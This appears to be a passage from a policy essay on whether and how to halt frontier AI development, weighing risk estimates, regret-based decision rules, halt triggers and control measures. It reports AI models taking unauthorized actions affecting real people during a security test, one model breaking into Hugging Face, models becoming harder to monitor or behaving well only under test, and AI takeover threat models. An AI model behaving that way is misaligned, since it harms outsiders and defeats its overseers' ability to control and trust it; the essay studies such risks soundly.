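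Few members of Congress have said much about losing control of AI. In mid-2026, before Coxon's resignation, *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, counted 40 members, about 7% of Congress, who had publicly discussed either loss of control or human-level AI. That number had been doubling every five and a half months, and at that rate it would pass half of Congress in another 15 months. But discussing a danger is a much smaller step than voting to halt an industry, and the essay counted only about three members who had engaged much more deeply.

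*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by making the rules too expensive for smaller competitors. Anthropic can afford risk assessments more easily than a startup could, but a waiting period would most hurt the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Sacks's charge is a reason for Congress to write the rules without relying on Anthropic's draft, but it doesn't show that the rules would fail to reduce the risk.

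Governments have also taken some joint steps. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also says that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends steps similar to his plan for evaluators inside companies. The hotline could be an early stage of the kind Scher and colleagues propose, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

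### How a halt could backfire

A halt that bound only careful developers would give careless ones, or the authoritarian states that worry Amodei, time to take the lead. The draft agreement avoids this problem in principle, because China would have to stop at the same time as the United States and each country could check the other with its own intelligence services. It is less convincing about a secret project within a member state. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders who suspected one might have to choose between tolerating it and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. Abandoning the agreement would restart the race with less trust than before.

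Computing power could also accumulate during a halt. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year for five years while training methods became three times as efficient each year. The largest possible training run would then use 32 times as many operations, and each operation would achieve 243 times as much, so developers could train with almost 7,800 times the effective computing power when the halt ended. A sudden end to the halt might be more dangerous than steady progress, because people would have no experience with the systems in between.

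An effective ban on research would remove the factor of 243 but leave the factor of 32. Scher and colleagues would also end the halt through a carefully monitored international project, so that companies didn't all restart at once. They considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the use of today's AI, so they decided against it. Their draft therefore gives other countries less time to respond to a violation than dismantling would.

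A ban might drive the work into hiding, since governments could conceal data centers and researchers could share forbidden methods privately. Scher and colleagues reply that a project on the scale of today's leading models needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. They doubt that any large secret government facility exists yet, but think governments may build some if they come to see AI as decisive for national power. This is an argument for acting early. A halt would also probably be easier to enforce in its first years than in its twentieth, when much smaller clusters might be enough for such a project.

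Whoever enforces the halt could also abuse their authority. Officials would track chips, watch training runs and question scientists, and an authoritarian government could use the same powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues think racing is worse, since an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people lasting control of the world. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

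Their reply is less persuasive to someone who is almost sure that alignment will fail. If it fails, the AI would take power instead of its owners, so the threat of a human dictator would be a small part of the case against racing. Such a person can still accept the risk that those enforcing a halt will abuse their powers, because extinction is worse. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% has more reason to worry about human dictators under both a race and a halt, and more reason to insist on limits to the enforcers' powers.

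Even an unsuccessful campaign for a halt could do harm. *The current bottleneck is political will* describes Dean Ball as taking superintelligence seriously but thinking that hasty regulation tends to lock in bad rules. It replies that if the risk of takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a bad law. But a bad law might leave the risk at 50% and make a better law harder to pass, so the size of the risk doesn't settle the disagreement.

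Ngo argues that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can lead people to race or to start new companies, as it arguably did with OpenAI. According to the essay, this is less likely than it was a decade ago because campaigners now have specific measures to ask for.

### What alignment research has achieved

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company gave up a product because researchers had found a fault in it, but the episode also shows that training can still produce a model that is less aligned than its developers expect.

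Some researchers have become more hopeful about what known methods could do. *The current bottleneck is political will* quotes Buck Shlegeris, who once thought that preventing AI misalignment would take deep new insights. He now thinks that about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, would probably remove much of the problem. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies will find time to carry out.

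SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of its rivals would score 59%. The scores rate how companies manage risk and don't estimate how much they reduce it. But if these practices do reduce risk, companies could become safer by adopting one another's, without any new discoveries.

More time for safety work can produce results too. Anthropic says delaying its next model let it move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Better security makes it harder for an AI to escape or for someone to steal it, but doesn't change the AI's goals.

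Results from models in use are less encouraging. In one test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, it took unauthorized actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking, so these figures don't show how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

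Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and several others partly to poor operational security. It also names two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in documents published with earlier models, but had not fixed them before they affected outsiders. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models are also becoming harder to monitor.

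The most useful outside assessment comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had judged that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic had aligned them well or had strong safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

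If limited capabilities are the main protection, it will weaken as the models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. The company's rating of the risk has already risen one step in a year, from "very low, but not fully negligible" for its models of summer 2025 (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

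METR's review was brief. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no cuts, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. The finding is therefore a well-informed opinion about one company rather than a full audit.

METR had much more access for its next study, which measured how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) instead reports that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Outsiders can't easily check either figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic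 removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research, though METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

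Alignment research has to speed up to keep pace with faster AI development. In the earlier model of research and time, safety work cuts a starting risk of 90% to 74% if superintelligence is two years away. If AI helped companies build it in one year, and safety work went no faster, the risk would be 81%. Safety researchers could cancel the effect by using AI to double their speed. That may be harder for them than for capabilities researchers, because it is easier to tell whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become trustworthy.

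### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has estimated how much the risk depends on political will. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes four plans for different levels of effort, plus a Plan E for a world that makes almost no effort. His percentage estimates cover only an AI takeover and leave out other catastrophes, such as a war that AI causes without taking control.

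| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years, with AI advancing slowly | About 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Between Plans A and D |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of 2 to 9 months | Between Plans A and D |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly doesn't care | A limited share of the company's computing power | About 45% |
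| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | About 75% |

On these figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove 84% of the risk. *The current bottleneck is political will* uses this comparison to argue for more political campaigning. It describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. It adds that Greenblatt now expects a smaller reduction in risk.

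Yet Greenblatt thinks most effort should go to Plans C and D, because a plan's importance depends on how likely the world is to need it as well as on how much risk remains when people follow it. Suppose the world has a 5% chance of following Plan A and a 50% chance of following Plan D (both probabilities are invented). Research that removed a tenth of the 7% risk under Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.035 percentage points. Research that removed a tenth of the 45% risk under Plan D would lower it by 0.5 × 4.5, or 2.25 points, about 64 times as much. Greenblatt therefore puts great weight on the staff and leaders of AI companies, who would carry out Plans C and D. Under Plan E hardly anyone would use the research, so the priority would be to create political will.

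It can still be worth trying to change which plan the world follows. Each percentage point of probability that a campaign shifted from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.38 points. To lower risk as much as the research on Plan D would, the campaign would have to make Plan A about six points more likely, or about 11 points if Plan A left a 25% risk instead of 7%. *The current bottleneck is political will* criticizes people who use Greenblatt's framework for treating political will as fixed when they could try to increase it. The essay says American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, so another advocate may achieve more than another researcher. Its author, who runs an organization that does such advocacy, advises readers to discount the argument accordingly.

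Greenblatt's percentages help show where people disagree. MIRI's leaders would put the risk under Plan C far higher than he does, because they don't think a few months with advanced AI would be enough to solve alignment. But the gap between 45% and 7% doesn't measure what a treaty would achieve. Governments might agree to one only after a frightening accident, which might be evidence that alignment is unusually hard. Or they might agree because they were unusually competent, in which case some of the extra safety would come from their competence rather than the treaty.

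In July 2026, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario for Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presented to a wider audience. The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. If superintelligence arrives by early 2028, as Jurkovic thinks it may, that deadline would be too late. Greenblatt also helped draft a rough plan, summarized in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, for what a responsible company should do under Plan C, including when it should pause. A company could begin much of that work while diplomats were still negotiating. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that seeking an international slowdown and preparing for a race are "not opposed to each other", although people working on one tend to estimate the risk differently from people working on the other.

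## Which policies make sense whether the risk is 10% or 90%?

Governments have to choose AI policies before anyone can settle whether the risk of catastrophe is 10% or 90%. They can look for a robust policy, which does acceptably well across the whole range even if it is not the best at any single estimate. Preparing for a halt is probably robust, and so are several cheaper measures that people with very different estimates already support. Whether an immediate halt is robust depends on how much society would lose from it and on what counts as "acceptably well".

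### Three tests of robustness

The strictest test is whether one policy dominates another, meaning that it does at least as well at every estimate of the risk and better at some. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated option, so the difficult choice is among the rest.

Another test uses regret, which is how much worse a policy does at a given level of risk than the best available policy would. Under the minimax regret rule, people choose the policy whose largest regret across the risk levels is smallest. They can instead weight each level of risk by how likely they think it is, and choose the policy with the best average result.

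The table shows how three policies fare on these tests, using invented numbers. One point of cost is as bad as one percentage point of added risk, and each policy's loss is its cost plus the risk that remains. Research alone removes 10% of the risk at no cost. Preparing a conditional halt, which would begin only if certain warning signs appeared, removes 40% at a cost of 1 point. Halting immediately removes 70% at a cost of 15 points.

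| Policy | Loss at 10% risk | Loss at 90% risk | Regret at 10% | Regret at 90% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 9 | 81 | 2 | 39 | 39 |
| Prepare a conditional halt | 7 | 55 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Halt immediately | 18 | 42 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Preparation does better than research alone at every risk above about 3%, so it is the better of the two across the whole range from 10% to 90%. But no policy is best across that whole range. Preparation does better than an immediate halt at 10% and worse at 90%, and the two are equal at a risk of about 47%, where 0.6*p* + 1 equals 0.3*p* + 15.

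The immediate halt narrowly wins on minimax regret because its largest regret is 11 points, compared with 13 for preparation. If the halt cost 18 points instead of 15, its largest regret would be 14 and preparation's would be 10, so preparation would win. The two policies tie at a cost of 16 points, and nobody can estimate the cost of halting AI development precisely enough to tell which side of that figure it falls on.

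Each policy's loss rises in a straight line with the risk, so its average loss depends only on a person's average estimate of the risk. Someone who considers 10% and 90% equally likely has an average estimate of 50% and should halt, because the average loss is 30 from halting and 31 from preparing. Someone who considers 10% three times as likely as 90% has an average estimate of 30% and should prepare, because the average loss is 19 from preparing and 24 from halting.

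Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but people still have to decide which estimates to count. If they add a column for a risk of 1%, closer to what superforecasters believe, the halt's largest regret rises to 14.4 and preparation wins. If they also add a column for 99%, preparation's largest regret rises to 15.7 and the halt wins again. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, raise a similar worry about methods that look for policies with satisfactory results in a wide range of futures. An analyst needs some way to measure how wide a range is, and that measure may itself depend on probabilities. But they also explain that people want such methods because a policy that is best according to someone's single best guess may be catastrophic according to other estimates that the evidence doesn't rule out.

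Adding an option can also change the answer, even if the rule doesn't choose that option. Suppose a new safety method would reduce the loss to 4 at a 10% risk but leave it at 81 at a 90% risk. Its largest regret is 39, so it isn't chosen. But adding it raises the halt's regret at 10% from 11 to 14, which makes preparation the winner instead. This is a good reason to check who wrote the list of options. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes that theorists have recognized this weakness since 1951. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, doesn't consider it a good reason to dismiss the rule.

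These tests also favor different policies on climate change. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) compared policies across 100 economic models of climate change. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximized average welfare, with every model given equal probability, took nearly thirty years longer. Emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. A similar imbalance would favor strict AI policy if halting too late were much worse than halting too early. In the invented table, the two mistakes are about equally bad, which is why a small change in cost reverses the result.

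Officials can look for robust policies without calculating regret. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives British policymakers several possible futures, none of them a prediction, to test their plans against.

### What real policies would do at each end

Independent evaluation, disclosure of safety measures and incident reporting all help outsiders learn what AI companies know. If the risk is 10%, these measures are an inexpensive way to find out whether that estimate is too low, and they also help people prevent ordinary accidents. If the risk is 90%, they will avert few catastrophes on their own, but a government needs information from inside the companies to know when to stop them. These measures can also give false reassurance. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a pessimist can support more testing without accepting a passed test as permission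 to continue. Whistleblower protection is useful at either estimate because employees may know about problems that a company has left out of its reports.

Companies also need to protect their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model. At a 10% risk, security mainly keeps dangerous tools away from criminals and hostile states. At 90%, a halt also can't succeed without it, since a thief could carry on after the developer stopped. Security doesn't change what a model will try to do, and companies could use it as an excuse to keep inspectors out.

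The value of verifying how people use computing power depends more on the risk estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 90% needs verification urgently, since rival countries won't trust each other to halt AI development without it. Someone who puts it at 10% would see verification as a precaution and worry more about the expense and the surveillance. Inspectors would have to visit data centers to check existing chips, but *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that remote checks might be enough if manufacturers designed new chips for the purpose. Developing such methods now is easy to justify at either estimate, though installing them everywhere is much easier to justify at 90%.

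A conditional commitment obliges a developer to stop, or to add protections, once its models reach a stated capability level. For example, a company whose model could automate AI research might have to stop training stronger ones until independent reviewers accepted its evidence of safety. The commitment imposes almost no burden if models never reach that level, so people who think the danger is remote can accept terms they would reject as an immediate rule. Pessimists have supported such commitments too. *We're not ready* makes an early case for them, although its author would have paused development worldwide at once and thought even decades might not be enough to prepare. For someone who puts the risk at 90%, a company's promise offers little protection if the company can rewrite it, or if nobody tests for the capability until after it appears. That person should therefore want a regulator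 to enforce the commitment, and want it to take effect at a capability level well below the dangerous one.

General social resilience includes measures such as faster vaccine production and more secure software. It is most useful if the risk is 10%, because most of AI's harm may then come from people who misuse it. It would probably do little to stop a hostile superintelligence, but it would make a long halt to AI development less harmful, since fewer people would die in other disasters during it.

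### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, made a detailed case for preparation in March 2026 in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He wants people to start "building the brakes", which means creating the option to slow or stop AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it.

Carlsmith begins with scenarios in which humanity will survive only if development slows down enough for safety research to succeed. Someone who admits that some of these scenarios are realistic, but opposes slowing down in any of them, is in effect planning for everyone to die if one occurs. This argument applies at 10% as well as at 90%. It doesn't show that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, so Carlsmith also considers the downsides of a delay.

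Carlsmith weighs delay much as Bostrom and Binder did, using a 0.75% annual chance that any given person dies and a 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On these figures, the minimum reduction in AI risk needed to justify another year of delay is between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of delay lowers a 90% risk by 9 points and a 10% risk by 1 point, which is enough in both cases. A 1% risk would fall by only 0.1 points. He therefore criticizes campaigners who favor a pause even at 1%, or who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before ending one.

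Carlsmith also agrees with Grace that the danger weakens the incentive to race. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and eventually 10% if both go slowly and share influence over the future. A country that expects its rival to race has good reason to race too. But if the rival is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. If the shared future is worth the average of what each country would create alone, going slowly is then better unless a country thinks its rival's world would be worth less than about a ninth of its own. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because each side does best to cooperate if the other will. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will race can cause it to do so. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would not have this reason to go slowly.

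He is fairly optimistic about regulation within one country. Companies could keep competing and keep their secrets, but before each dangerous step they would have to convince a neutral regulator that it was safe, much as aircraft makers do. He would repeat this check at each new level of capability, because a single pause might not solve the problem permanently.

An international agreement is harder, partly because training keeps getting more efficient. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a leading developer's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. The estimate is uncertain, and its range of 5 to 14 months per halving means the larger project could need anywhere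 from 1.4 to 3.9 years. Progress might slow during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a world-ending AI, but he doubts it could be confident for decades.

Rival countries would also have trouble deciding when to end a halt. To show that its next model was safe, the United States might have to reveal its most valuable methods to inspectors, some of whom might pass them to China. If China had a secret project, the leak would speed it up and shorten the time a halt could last. The countries could share all their methods, but the leading country would give up its advantage. They could also halt without agreeing on how to resume, but Carlsmith considers that a serious flaw because he doesn't expect a halt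 to last forever.

Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power, especially if governments merged AI development into a single project or one country used military superiority to stop everyone else. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states. He thinks some people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit these dangers. He also thinks the dangers could make a particular halt a mistake even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

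He rejects the view that people in AI safety should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban. If a halt will probably last a few years at most, someone has to use those years to make AI safer. He would concede more to people who are very confident that only a ban lasting decades can save humanity, but he sees no good reason for that confidence. He therefore disagrees with MIRI largely about how hard alignment is and how long a halt could last. Both would want many of the same systems for tracking chips and inspecting data centers.

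### Where people who disagree have agreed

In April 2025, the forecast *AI 2027* described AI transforming the world within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That September, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between these positions. Two months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, nevertheless published a statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

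Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement by five people who agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would require companies to disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to test models during training as well as at the end. They also support stronger whistleblower protection, legal protection for outside researchers and more technical expertise in government. They would not let current AIs control nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. All five think that rapid improvement of AI in secret could be catastrophic, though they disagree about whether such rapid improvement is likely.

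Their agreement covers the period before "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything top human experts can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it in a laboratory and will need feedback from the real world, which will limit the pace. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. When its authors signed the statement, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They also consider alignment essential at that point because they expect other ways of controlling AI to fail as it becomes superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor trust those other controls more. The statement doesn't call for a halt or for preparations to make one possible, so it supports the information measures described above much more than it supports measures for stopping AI development.

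Preparation for a slowdown has since gained broad support. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* the next month disagreed about how urgent the danger was. In statements that Mowshowitz collected, Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao said people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. They could sign the same letter because it asked for tools and left open when to use them. Just after the letter appeared, its signatories made up about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Some of the other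 employees may have agreed but preferred not to sign publicly.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on broader goals. They argue that people need to keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI, and that rival powers need enough stability to make this possible. Hardly anyone would object to these goals, but a government couldn't use them to decide when to stop a training run.

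### Too weak, or a first step to prohibition?

For someone who puts the risk at 90%, preparation looks far too weak, since it still leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe in the invented table. Soares called the employees' letter "softpedaling" and wanted it to ask for an option to stop. He compared AI to a bridge, arguing that officials would close it immediately if experts disagreed about whether its chance of destroying civilization was 2–20% or more than 90%. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought the word "stop" would have driven many signatories away.

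The bridge comparison is persuasive about what people should want, but no single government can stop AI everywhere the way a city can close a bridge. A pessimist therefore also has to consider which campaign is more likely to succeed. At a 90% risk, the immediate halt in the table is 39 points better than research alone, and preparation is 26 points better. Campaigning for preparation is therefore better if it is more than one and a half times as likely to succeed. This argument fails if politicians treat preparation as a substitute for action and never slow or stop AI. Pessimists can reduce that danger by insisting on stated triggers and a date by which the tools for doing so must work.

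People who put the risk at 10% may have the opposite worry, that once officials can stop AI development, a temporary halt will become a permanent ban, as has sometimes happened with cautious rules about other technologies. By the table's figures, if preparation led to an unnecessary immediate halt at 10% risk, the total loss, including the loss from preparing, would be 19 points instead of 7. Preparation would be worse than research alone if the chance of such a halt were above one in six. As safeguards, Carlsmith suggests expiry dates, transparency and dividing authority among independent bodies. Clear conditions for resuming would also help, since a halt without them is hard to distinguish from a ban. These safeguards can fail, especially if frightened voters don't want development to resume, so optimists have good reason to negotiate them before officials gain the power to impose a halt.

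### What should trigger a halt?

According to the table, governments should move from preparing to halting when the risk passes 47%. They can't observe the risk, so they need to agree on evidence that would persuade people who started with different estimates.

One possible trigger is the automation of AI research. Axios reported that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code by June 2026. METR estimates that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. But the effect on the pace of progress is still unclear, because a shortage of chips or data could hold research back even if AI did nearly all the work. A sustained acceleration in what models can do would therefore be a better trigger than the share of tasks AI performs. It would also be evidence against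 Narayanan and Kapoor's view that contact with the real world will keep progress gradual.

Alignment failures are more direct evidence. Officials could act if developers repeatedly failed to fix a known problem before releasing stronger models, if models behaved well only when they recognized a test, or if monitors could no longer follow what models were doing. The 2026 incidents have already changed some opinions. Mowshowitz opposed a forced slowdown until an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt its work to fix severe misalignment. Evidence should be able to lower estimates too, so pessimists should become less worried if tests correctly predict how several generations of stronger models behave in use.

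Better ways to halt AI development also justify halting at a lower level of risk. If verification and clear rules for resuming cut the losses caused by a halt from 15 points to 5, the risk threshold for halting would fall from 47% to about 13%. A halt would also become more urgent if cheaper training methods were about to make it impossible to enforce.

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence is reliable and arrives in time. The table gives preparation a fixed effect and leaves out the loss caused by any later halt. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and a test will reveal which. Governments prepare, which adds 1 point to their loss, and then halt only if the risk is 90%. Their average loss is 26.5 points, compared with 30 for halting at once. If the test missed a 90% risk one time in five, the average loss would rise to 30.4 points, slightly worse than halting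 at once. If the test were perfect but a late halt removed 60% of the risk instead of 70%, the average loss would be 31 points.

People would still have to decide what to do when the evidence is ambiguous. They could let development continue unless officials show that it is dangerous, or stop it unless developers show that it is safe. In its review of Anthropic, METR tentatively called the risk low but the evidence inadequate. That finding would allow development to continue under the first rule and might stop it under the second. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may prefer to leave the burden of proof with officials while models are still weak. At 90%, putting the burden on developers makes much more sense.
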